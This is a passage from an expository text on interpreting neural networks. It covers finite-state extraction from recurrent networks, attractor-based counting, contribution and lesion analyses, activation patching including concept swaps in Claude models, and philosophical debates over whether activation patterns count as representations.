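| Second number | 0.31 (A) | 0.62 (B) | 0.24 (A) | 0.48 (B) | 0.96 (C) | 0.92 (C) |

The outputs agree for five steps and then differ. Starting ten times closer together would delay the split by only about three steps. Kolen also described a recurrent network with three hidden units that behaves this way. When he started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, all the runs gave the same output at first, but by step 17 some gave A and others B.

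His other argument is that the type of machine depends on how the observer divides the space. For example, a point goes round a circle, and at regular intervals an observer writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l of almost equal length. Across points with different speeds, these runs form a language that no finite-state machine can produce, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no limit. If the observer adds a central region, "c", describing the language requires a still more powerful type of grammar. The record also depends on how often the observer checks. A point that goes round every twelve seconds gives runs of six if checked every second and runs of three if checked every two seconds.

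This example shows that the observer's choices affect the description, but it does not prove Kolen's claim that one system can appear to belong to several classes of complexity. A single point with a fixed speed produces at most three different runs of r and l, which a finite-state machine can easily describe. The more complex languages appear only when he pools many points with different speeds.

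The argument from diverging patterns is stronger, but it shows only that extraction can fail. Kolen chose the weights of his three-unit network to make nearby patterns diverge. Training on a finite-state grammar should instead favor weights that bring patterns closer together, because the network has to treat many different beginnings alike.

Some of the evidence from Giles and colleagues also counts against Kolen. On a simpler grammar with four states, the number of states before minimisation kept rising with q, but after training the minimised machine had four states whatever the value of q. The partition is therefore unlikely to have produced this result. Minimisation also applies Kolen's own definition of a state, since it merges states with the same future behaviour. But it can't split a cell whose patterns behave differently, so it only partly answers him. And for the random grammar,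 most values of q gave other machines.

Other researchers changed the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the gradual hidden activity with sudden steps, while Das and Mozer made the network form clusters during training. Kolen replied that good algorithms for learning finite-state grammars already existed, so there was little point in forcing a network to act as a finite-state machine. He accepted extraction for an engineer who wants only the machine, but objected to using the machine to explain how the network works.

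Omlin and Giles (1996) say in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks trained to act as finite-state machines can perform worse on long strings because their learned states are unstable. They gave a method for setting the weights directly instead of training them.

Later extraction methods relied less on a fixed grid. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici built states from the network's functional behaviour, which is closer to Kolen's definition. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained faithful machines for every language in a standard set of small test grammars. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes extraction from networks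 like those of Giles and colleagues as relatively stable.

Extraction seems reliable for small finite-state grammars that a network has learned well, provided that the extracted machine stays the same under finer partitions and predicts the network's behaviour on long new strings. Neither check would make extraction reliable if the network doesn't behave like a finite-state machine at all.

### Attractors and a network that counts

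Kolen's alternative was to treat recurrent networks as dynamical systems, which means describing how their activity moves. If the same input keeps arriving, the hidden pattern often settles at a fixed point, a pattern that the update equation leaves unchanged. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby patterns move towards it. Close to a fixed point, and along a suitable direction, the distance d from it changes by roughly the same factor at each step:

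d(t + 1) ≈ λ d(t)

The factor λ is an eigenvalue of the update near the fixed point. Differences between nearby patterns shrink if the absolute value of λ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If λ is negative, the activity also jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other at every step. Clustering is safer where differences shrink, because patterns in the same cell are then more likely to keep behaving alike.

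The best-known application is to a network that counts. The network has to read strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and predict each next symbol. Once the b's begin, it has to predict when they will end. No finite-state machine can do this for strings of every length, because it would need a new state for every number of a's.

*Learning to count without a counter* (Wiles and Elman, 1995) describes an early version in which each network had only two hidden units and the training strings had up to 11 a's. After two million inputs, only four of the 20 networks could handle strings with 12 a's, and one of these could handle 18. After another million, none could go beyond 11. In the successful network, one unit oscillated in smaller and smaller swings while the a's arrived, and the other in larger and larger swings during the b's. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring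 and letting it unwind. They had expected a unit whose activity rose with each a.

An idealised version shows why this works. Start at a distance of 1 from a fixed point, and let λ be −0.5 for each a and −2 for each b. After three a's and three b's, the distances are:

| Symbol read | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |

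The swings return to their original size exactly when the number of b's equals the number of a's. An output unit can therefore signal the end of the string once the size of d exceeds, say, 0.75. In the real network the two phases involve different hidden units, so the pattern at the end of the a's has to set the starting point for the b's.

The rates also explain the limits. If λ were −1.9 for each b, the final distance after n a's and n b's would be 0.95 to the power n. This is 0.77 for five of each but only 0.74 for six, so the network would fail from six onwards. Wiles and Elman extended their network's range to 85 a's by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand.

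Extracting a finite-state machine would be misleading here. With cells 0.01 wide, the idealised network would appear to have a separate state for each of roughly the first seven a's, after which the swings are too small to tell apart. Cells ten times narrower would add about three more states. As Kolen warned, the number of states would keep growing as the partition became finer, while the two rates would stay the same.

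Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) analysed a simple recurrent network that solved this task by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended the result to tasks in which networks also copy and store counts. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) described a related solution for a simple palindrome language. Tiňo, Horne and Giles (2001) note that such networks often imitate a stack using saddle points, which are fixed points that attract activity along some directions and repel it along others.

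Wiles and Elman called extending this kind of analysis to networks with more hidden units a major challenge, because the units can interact in much more complicated ways. Like distances between patterns, the rates don't determine what the activity represents, and we can call the distance from the fixed point a count only if we know the task.

### State tracking in recent recurrent networks

Interest in these rates has revived with language models such as Mamba and DeltaNet, which use a recurrent layer without the logistic function. In the simplest case, each hidden unit follows

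h(t) = a h(t − 1) + c

where a and c depend on the current input. Leaving out the logistic function makes it possible to combine many steps and train on long texts efficiently. The price is that a limit on a directly limits what the unit can keep track of.

Parity, one of the tasks from the 1986 chapter, is a simple test when the digits arrive one at a time, because the answer must flip between odd and even at every 1. If a is between 0 and 1, a long run of 1s moves h towards a fixed point, where one more 1 makes almost no difference. If a equals 1, h can keep a running total, but telling odd totals from even ones requires more precision as the total grows. If a = −1 and c = 0 for each 1, h alternates between 1 and −1, and its sign gives the answer.

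Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear recurrent networks with limited precision cannot solve parity if all their eigenvalues are positive. Allowing negative eigenvalues let both Mamba and DeltaNet learn parity. Counting modulo three needs something like a rotation by 120 degrees, which real-valued units can't produce unless they act on one another. A network without the necessary eigenvalues might still fit short strings well enough that an analyst could extract a plausible two-state machine for parity from it. The analyst would have to test the machine on much longer strings to discover the mistake.

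## Whether the network uses the information in its hidden units

A successful probe shows that a property can be worked out from the network's hidden activity. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. If the network does use it, the output depends on the activity because of the information the activity carries, so changing the activity to indicate something else should change the output to match.

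An invented network that chooses a singular or plural verb for a noun shows the difference between containing information and using it. The network has three hidden units, with outgoing weights of 4, 4 and 0. The output unit has a threshold of 2 and selects the plural verb if its total is above zero.

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total input to output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
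| dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | +6 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| rocks | 1 | 1 | 0 | +6 |

Units 1 and 2 both code grammatical number, and unit 3 codes whether the noun is animate. A probe that reads unit 3 identifies animate nouns perfectly. It could also pass tests with held-out nouns and shuffled labels, because unit 3 does contain that information. But unit 3 has an outgoing weight of zero, so the network's choice of verb can't depend on it.

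### Contributions to the output

In a larger network, the analyst can multiply each hidden unit's activity by its outgoing weight and study the products. Sanger introduced this method, called contribution analysis, in 1989. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe it, the contribution of a unit to an output is

c = w × a × s

where w is the outgoing weight, a is the unit's activity, and s is +1 if the correct output is on and −1 if it is off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer. For "dogs", the three hidden units contribute 4, 4 and 0, so the animacy unit drops out of the analysis. Sanger argued that contributions are more informative than weights or activities alone, because a large weight has little effect if the unit is nearly off, and a very active unit has little effect if its weight is small.

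Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He computed the principal components of the contributions to one output unit or from one hidden unit. The tables for output units showed how the hidden units together produced a phoneme, and the tables for hidden units showed which functions a single unit served.

Contributions can still mislead if they cancel. In the four-pattern example of principal components, the output unit has weights of 10 and −10. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation whether the analysis uses activities or products (leaving out s). But the output unit adds the products, so this variation cancels and the unit uses only the other 10%.

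Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks with connections that skip layers. They used cascade-correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time and connects every unit to all later ones. They put the contributions from input units and hidden units into one table and computed its principal components. An analysis of hidden activity alone would leave out the input units' direct contributions. In the exclusive-or network with one hidden unit, for example, these supply half of what reaches the output when both inputs are on.

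One task was to add two digits and report whether the sum was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In each of three networks, one component separated "greater" from "less", and another separated "equal" from "unequal". The hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal. It did not have to do the addition, because every unit sums its inputs.

Shultz and Elman's results for another task are harder to interpret. The network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals, where every point (x, y) on one spiral has an opposite point (−x, −y) on the other. Opposite points had similar scores on the principal components, although the task was to separate them. Shultz and Elman thought the networks were using the spirals' symmetry, but some of the similarity comes from the definition of a contribution. Moving to the opposite point reverses both the sign of an input's activity and s,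 so the contribution of a direct connection from that input stays the same.

Shultz and Elman acknowledged that multiplying by s seemed to obscure part of the solution, and that a network has no access to the correct answer while it is producing its own. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) left s out in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*. Without s, however, the products no longer show whether a unit helps or hinders the correct answer.

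### Output weights and the effects of damage

An output unit's total input is the sum of each hidden unit's activation multiplied by its connection weight, minus the output unit's threshold. Bullinaria used these totals as coordinates for the hidden-unit patterns in his reading network, so each of the 38 phoneme units provided one direction. The directions were nearly at right angles, averaging 84 degrees apart. On a plot for the long and short sounds of "i", a word's position shows how strongly the network favours each sound.

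Bullinaria used these plots to explain what happened when he damaged the network by multiplying all weights and thresholds by a number between 0 and 1. This flattens the logistic functions, so every hidden activity drifts towards 0.5. With all hidden units at 0.5, the total for every phoneme would be far below zero, averaging about −50. The patterns therefore all drift in roughly the same direction, and those that start nearest to a boundary tend to cross it first. These patterns mostly belong to rare exception words such as "pint", which the network then pronounces to rhyme with "tint". People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

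The account fits the simulations well, but Bullinaria drew the plots after running them. Five of the six kinds of damage he tried affected some types of word more than others, and all five produced something like surface dyslexia. None produced phonological dyslexia, in which people can no longer read invented words.

An analyst can also use contributions to predict the effect of removing a single connection. Bullinaria divided each contribution by the total of all contributions, including the threshold. If this ratio is above 1, removing the connection reverses the sign of the total and changes the answer. For "dogs" in the verb network, unit 1 has a ratio of 4/6, or 0.67, so removing it doesn't change the answer. If an analyst removes N connections at once, ratios above 1/N become risky. Removing both number units lowers the total for "dogs" to −2, and the network chooses the singular verb.

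In a simple model that Bullinaria had studied with Nick Chater, every input pattern depended on at least one connection with a ratio above 1 when the network had the minimum number of hidden units. When it had more than about 150 hidden units, no pattern depended on such a connection. Bullinaria found it worrying that a network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units to become reasonably robust.

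Output-weight projections work best with a single hidden layer and one output unit for each answer. In a network with loops or many layers, it is often easier to remove something and see what the network can no longer do.

### Lesions in a network that reads for meaning

In a lesion study, researchers remove or disturb part of a trained network and record the errors it makes. One of the best known is Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's 1991 study, which Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe in detail and extend in *Deep Dyslexia*. People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". If separate parts of the reading system deal with spelling and with meaning, it is unclear why damage almost always produces both kinds of error.

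Hinton and Shallice trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spelling. The words fell into five categories of eight: animals, foods, body parts, indoor objects and outdoor objects. The network had 28 input units for letters, 40 hidden units, and 68 output units for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 hidden units, called clean-up units, received activity from the meaning units and sent activity back to them. For each word, the network updated its units seven times. After about 1,000 passes through the words, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value.

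Each lesion either removed a random share of the units in a layer or the connections between two layers, or added noise to the weights. Hinton and Shallice made ten versions of each lesion and tested all 40 words on each version. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting pattern of meaning with the correct patterns. They counted a response only if the highest similarity was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 above the next highest, and otherwise scored the trial as an omission.

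They sorted the errors into four types. Reading "cat" as "cot" is a visual error, because the words share letters. Reading it as "dog" is a semantic error, "rat" is both visual and semantic, and "mug" counts as unrelated. To estimate how often each type would occur by chance, they assumed that a damaged network picked words at random. Among all pairs of different words in the set, 36% were visually similar, 18% were in the same category and 6% were both.

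Every kind of lesion produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance, except damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired the network least. Damage near the letters tended to produce more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units tended to produce more semantic ones. But even damage confined to the clean-up part of the network produced more visual errors than expected by chance.

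Plaut and Shallice explain this with attractors. The network starts with a rough pattern of meaning, and the clean-up units help pull it to the exact pattern for a word. Words with similar spellings tend to start from similar rough patterns, and words with similar meanings have attractors close together. A lesion anywhere can distort the regions from which activity reaches each attractor, so a word may end up at the attractor of another word with a similar spelling or meaning.

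Hinton and Shallice's damaged networks often carried information that they could not turn into a response. When all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units were removed, the network got 40% of words right and omitted the rest. Yet in 91.7% of the omissions, the pattern was closest to the average for the correct category (chance is 20%). Within that category, it was closest to the correct word 87.5% of the time (chance is 12.5%). A probe would have found the word's meaning in most of these omissions.

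### How a lesion can mislead

The effect of damaging a network can depend on the random weights it had before training. After Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units in one network, it still got 75% of food words right, but at most 34% in any other category. The effect did not appear in a second network, which differed only in its random starting weights. Anyone who had trained only the first network could have wrongly concluded that food words generally depend less on those connections.

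The kind of damage can also matter. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, compared ways of damaging a network, such as cutting connections, removing units, scaling weights, and adding noise to weights or activity. An earlier study of a network that names objects had found that cutting connections affected all objects alike, while adding noise to the weights affected animals more than man-made objects. Its researchers had linked the two kinds of damage to different brain diseases. Guest and colleagues reproduced the result with one set of training items. With another set used by the same research group, cutting connections made man-made objects harder to name than animals. In a different network, which produced sequences of everyday actions, every kind of damage except scaling the weights had much the same effect.

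A lesion may also have no effect because other units do the same job. In the verb network, removing either unit 1 or unit 2 alone lowers the total for plural nouns from +6 to +2, which still selects the plural verb. Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the network can't mark a plural when both are removed.

Damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while the same total amount of damage spread across both sides can be catastrophic. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found the same difference in a recurrent network and in simple feedforward ones.

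A lesion can also make a unit seem to carry information that it does not carry. Suppose that the verb network has a fourth hidden unit with an activity of 1 for every noun and an outgoing weight of −3, and that the output unit has a threshold of −1 instead of 2. These changes cancel, so all the totals are the same as before. Removing the new unit raises the total for singular nouns from −2 to +1, so the network gives every noun a plural verb. The unit carried no information about the noun, because its activity was always 1. The network fails because the lesion sets that activity to 0, a state that the network did not encounter in training.

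Setting the fourth unit to its average activity would avoid this problem, but averages can also create unusual states. If both number units are set to their average of 0.5, the total is +2 for every noun, and the network again produces only plural verbs.

### Replacing part of a hidden pattern

A better test, often called activation patching, uses activity that the network produced for another input. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the hidden pattern from one run into the other, and lets that run finish. If we copy the number units from "dogs" into the run for "dog", the total rises from −2 to +6 and the verb becomes plural. Copying the animacy unit from "rock" into the run for "dog" changes neither.

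Copying the whole hidden layer's activations from a run on one input into a run on another would not show whether the network uses the property. If everything that reaches the output passes through that layer, the network has to produce the first input's output, whatever the hidden units represent. The test is useful only if the analyst replaces just the part of the activation pattern that supposedly carries the property.

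Replacing only part of an activation pattern can create combinations that never occur normally, and the results may depend on the direction of the copy. Copying unit 1 alone from "dogs" into "dog" gives a total of +2 and a plural verb. Copying it from "dog" into "dogs" also gives +2, so the verb stays plural. An analyst who tried only the first copy would conclude that unit 1 controls the verb by itself, while one who tried only the second would conclude that it has no role.

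In the strictest version of the test, researchers use their hypothesis about a hidden pattern to predict the specific output that changing it will produce. When they lesion units, they can usually predict only that performance will get worse, which can happen for many reasons. If a hidden pattern stands for "spider", replacing it with the pattern for "ant" should change the network's answer about how many legs the animal has from eight to six. A change to seven would show that the pattern affects the answer, but not that it stands for the animal.

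### Swapping concepts in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues applied this test to several versions of Claude, a large language model. For every word (strictly, every token) in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the hidden activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later in the text. In the last layer, the output weights give such directions. For earlier layers, the researchers also had to estimate how a small change in the hidden pattern h affects the final pattern:

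J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the output weights by J gives one direction per word, which extends output-weight projections back through the later layers.

The researchers swapped two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction was in the hidden pattern and exchanging the two amounts. They left the rest of the pattern unchanged. For example, if the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the pattern (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.5). The real directions are not at right angles, so the calculation has to allow for their overlap.

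One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was strongly active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested 50 questions of this kind, each with an alternative chosen at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer that fit the alternative became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

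Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. If the direction for "spider" had worked because it already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a simple probe for the unspoken concept and split its direction into two parts. The first part, a combination of up to 25 word directions, typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the word directions in later layers. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

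In another experiment, the model used the same information for some tasks but not for others. It read a short passage in Spanish and did one of four things: named the language, answered a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continued the passage, or said whether the passage switched language partway through. The researchers could read "Spanish" from the hidden activity in all four cases. They then swapped it for "French" while the model was reading the question. Across eight passages, the named language and the answers that depended on it changed in essentially every trial, for instance from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, and its detection of language switches was largely unaffected.

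The model must still have had some information about the passage's language, because it continued the passage in Spanish. It could have gotten this information from the hidden activity for the passage itself, which the swap left unchanged. The result shows only that those two tasks did not depend on one candidate representation, the direction for the word "Spanish" at the swapped positions.

The method also failed fairly often. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active along its word direction, which was typical of numbers. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers in some other form, or the method may have the wrong directions for them. Hugging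 Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so researchers outside the company that makes Claude can try the technique.

### When almost any hypothesis fits

A swap test is only as good as the mapping from the hypothesis to the hidden activity. If the analyst may choose any mapping, a false hypothesis can pass every test. Suppose someone claims that the verb network works out whether a noun has an odd number of letters and whether it is animate, and chooses the plural verb if exactly one of these is true. The claim is absurd, but it gives the correct verb for all four nouns:

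| Noun | Hidden pattern | Odd number of letters | Animate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0, 1) | yes | yes | singular |
| dogs | (1, 1, 1) | no | yes | plural |
| rock | (0, 0, 0) | no | no | singular |
| rocks | (1, 1, 0) | yes | no | plural |

A supporter of this hypothesis can use the table as the mapping. To make "dogs" odd without changing whether it is animate, they replace (1, 1, 1) with (0, 0, 1), the only pattern listed as odd and animate. The hypothesis predicts a singular verb, and the network produces one. Every other swap also succeeds, because each change of "odd" also changes the number units. The mapping therefore supplies the link between "odd" and number that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

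Requiring each property to have a single direction would rule out this mapping. The patterns for odd and even words are arranged like the cases in exclusive-or, so no weighted sum can separate them. Testing the mapping on new nouns could also show that it is wrong. If "goat" produces the same hidden pattern as "dog", the mapping classifies it as having an odd number of letters, but it has four.

Restricting the analyst to directions is less of a safeguard in a large hidden layer. When Bullinaria's network had many spare hidden units, he could find a direction that separated even random groups of words. He was reading a property from activity rather than changing it, but an analyst who searches for a direction that makes a swap succeed has the same freedom, and has many more directions to search in a large network.

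The language-model experiments are less open to this objection because Gurnee and colleagues computed their word directions from general text rather than fitting them to the questions about spiders or countries. They still had to choose which layers to change and how strongly. An analyst who does fit a mapping to the hypothesis can check the result by fitting mappings for several deliberately false hypotheses in the same way and testing them all on new inputs. The swaps support the original hypothesis only if they succeed clearly more often for it than for the false ones.

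## When an activation pattern counts as a representation

A successful swap is evidence that a network uses part of an activation pattern, but whether that part is also a representation depends on what we require of representations. Some philosophers accept that activation patterns represent things, but deny that they do so in the way thoughts and beliefs do. Others doubt that most activation patterns represent anything.

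### Thoughts made of parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave the best-known argument of the first kind:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts are mental representations made of the same parts, just as the two sentences are made of the same words.
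3. The states of a connectionist network have causes and effects, but no parts of this kind.
4. A network can therefore explain systematicity only by implementing a machine that does have such parts, such as an ordinary computer. It is then a theory of how the brain runs that machine, and the machine is the theory of thought.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* calls this a potentially devastating dilemma.

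To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse.

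The third premise depends on a strict notion of a part, or constituent. A representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves representations. For example, a machine could write "A" on a tape whenever "A&B" appears there. The expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", and the machine can apply the same rule to any expression of the form "P&Q". A network could make the same inference using one node that stands for "A&B" and activates another node that stands for "A", but the first node doesn't contain the second. The first node's label has parts, but the label has no effect on what the network does.

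Fodor and Pylyshyn say that nothing changes if each node is a pattern over many units. A pattern over 80 units has 80 parts, but the parts need not mean anything individually, so the whole pattern may be as unstructured as a single node.

Giving the units meanings of their own doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary activates units for "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally then activates the same units as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. We could add more specific units, such as "agent of loving Mary", but we would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

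### Parts that are recoverable but not present

Paul Smolensky's reply was that an activation pattern can combine several parts without giving any of them its own units. His method, the tensor product, multiplies every number in the code for a thing by every number in the code for its role, and then adds up the results. Suppose that the codes are (1, 1) for John, (1, −1) for the girl, (1, 1) for the agent and (1, −1) for the patient. Leaving out the verb, we get:

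| Thought | Agent part | Patient part | Sum (activation pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| The girl loves John | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

To find the agent, we multiply the first two numbers of the pattern by the corresponding numbers in the agent code and add the products, then do the same with the last two. The first pattern gives (2, 2), which is twice the code for John, and the second gives (2, −2), which is twice the code for the girl. The two thoughts share their ingredients, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise requires, but no group of units in (2, 0, 0, 2) holds the pattern for John as agent, (1, 1, 1, 1).

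In 1990, Tim van Gelder drew a general distinction between concatenative compositionality, in which producing the whole also produces its parts, as in a sentence or symbols on a tape, and other ways of representing structure. He argued that a system can have structured representations without concatenation, provided that there are reliable ways to build the whole from its parts and recover the parts again.

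Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that structure has to be explicitly present to affect what a system does. If a network must extract "John" and "the girl" from the pattern before it can use them, it is just implementing a symbol machine with an extra decoding step.

*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) describes an experiment, first published in 1990, meant to show that the extraction step is unnecessary. The first of its two networks was an encoder of a type invented by Jordan Pollack, which learned to copy three items of 13 numbers each through a hidden layer of only 13 units. The hidden pattern then served as a compressed code for all three items. That pattern could itself be an item at the next stage, so the encoder could compress a whole sentence phrase by phrase. Chalmers trained it on 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive forms,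 such as "Michael is loved by John".

The second network had 13 input units, 13 hidden units and 13 output units. It received the compressed code for an active sentence and had to output the code for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50. When he decoded the outputs, all 50 were the correct passive sentences. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was also 100% correct.

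The result is good evidence that a network can be sensitive to structure in a compressed pattern, because a network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest. It is less clear that the second network worked without extraction, because its hidden layer could in principle have separated the names before rearranging them, and correct outputs alone cannot rule this out.

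The test sentences were also not entirely new, because the encoder had already been trained on all 250 sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when trained on a random sample. The paper attributes this to the way the words were coded and reports 100% generalisation with a different code. Each position in the sentence also had only five options, so a random 75 of the 125 sentences almost certainly included every name in every position. Robert Hadley proposed a harder test, which he called strong systematicity. A network passes it if it can handle "Mary loves John" even though "Mary" was never a subject in training.

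Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning would rule out constituents even in a network that implements an ordinary computer, although everyone agrees that such a network can have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for these networks, but Chalmers could find nothing in their argument that justifies it. They say that distributed patterns *can* be unstructured, but they needed to show that the patterns *must* be unstructured unless the network implements a symbol machine.

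Fodor and McLaughlin's remaining objection was that a network can be systematic but doesn't have to be, so connectionism doesn't explain why human thought always is. Chalmers replied that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a symbolic program can also have rules that let it recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Both kinds of theory need further assumptions to explain systematicity.

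Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that connectionists are committed to networks having representations, and they dispute only the structure of those representations. Even if their argument succeeds, a pattern with no constituents can represent an edge or a vowel.

### A separate state for each belief

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used two small networks to argue that connectionism threatens the ordinary idea of a belief. One network stored 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and the other stored 17.

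Their argument starts from the ordinary view of beliefs as separate states. We can gain or lose one while keeping most of the others, and one can cause an action that another plays no part in. Someone who believes that a shop sells milk and stamps may go there only for the milk. In the networks, however, every judgement uses the same weights and hidden units, and no part of either network stores just one proposition. They conclude that if the mind works like this, there are no beliefs of the ordinary kind.

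One reply is that the search for separate states should have focused on regions of activation space. When a network processes "dogs have fur", its hidden layer has a particular activation pattern, which can fall in a region that makes the network answer "true". The region can have its own causal role even though every unit contributes to every pattern. In 2007, Nicholas Shea likewise proposed that the vehicles of content, the physical states that represent, are clusters of activation patterns. Networks with different numbers of units can have corresponding clusters, so they can share a representation.

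This reply works better for judgements than for beliefs. The pattern for "dogs have fur" exists only while the network is processing that proposition, but people still believe dogs have fur when thinking about something else. Between judgements, the network's knowledge is in its weights.

But a direction can be a separate state there too. Suppose an output unit has two inputs and should give a total of 1 for each of two facts, coded (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can store both by adding half of each code to the weights, which gives (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0). Both facts contribute to both weights. If we subtract (0.5, 0.5), the total for the first fact drops to 0 and the total for the second stays at 1, so we have removed one fact without affecting the other. This works perfectly only because the two codes are at right angles. If they overlapped, removing one fact would also weaken or strengthen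 the other.

The argument therefore shows that a network need not have a separate *place* for each belief, but not that it has no separate state for each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another common reply, that these networks have no recurrent connections and so can't explain even short-term memory. They may be too simple to show what beliefs are in a human brain.

### Relays and representations

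Ramsey's 2007 challenge applies to simpler representations as well:

1. A state is a representation only if it does a job in the system that is best described as representing. Ramsey calls this the job description.
2. Responding reliably to something is not such a job.
3. Researchers often call a hidden unit a representation of something only because it responds to that thing and passes activity on.
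4. Such a unit is just a causal relay, and calling it a representation explains nothing further.

The pancreas is a standard illustration of the second premise. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) notes that its beta-cells respond electrically to blood sugar much as neurons respond to stimuli, but that few philosophers would say the cells represent blood sugar the way brains represent the contents of thought.

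The invented network that chooses singular and plural verbs seems open to the same objection. The input "dogs" turns on the two number units, which turn on the plural verb. This causal explanation is complete without any reference to representation.

It does not explain why the verb is correct. Shea's later account, from 2018, uses representation to explain this. Burnston's *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* summarises the account in three main elements. First, the system must have a task function, an outcome that it produces reliably because of natural selection, design or learning. Second, it must have internal states that stand in an "exploitable relation" to features of the world that matter for the task. This relation may be a correlation, or a correspondence between the structure of the states and that of the world. Third, the system must process these states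 in a way that makes use of the relation.

The number units meet these conditions. Their activity correlates with whether the noun is plural, the correct verb depends on whether the noun is plural, and the output weights use the correlation. The animacy unit fails the last condition because the output doesn't depend on its activity. On Shea's account, that activity is therefore not a representation, however well a probe can decode animacy from it.

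The beta-cells are harder to exclude. Their activity correlates with blood sugar, and evolution has shaped the body to use that activity to control insulin release. Shea adds that a useful explanation will generally involve different contents at different stages of processing, which a single relay doesn't have. This would probably exclude the beta-cells, but it would also make many networks with a single hidden layer borderline cases. It seems better to accept that the boundary is gradual than to look for a definition that classifies every cell as expected.

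Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions that are easier to test, for language models. An activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition and swaps test the second. Testing the third requires a way to determine what the pattern should have indicated.

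### When a hidden pattern misfires

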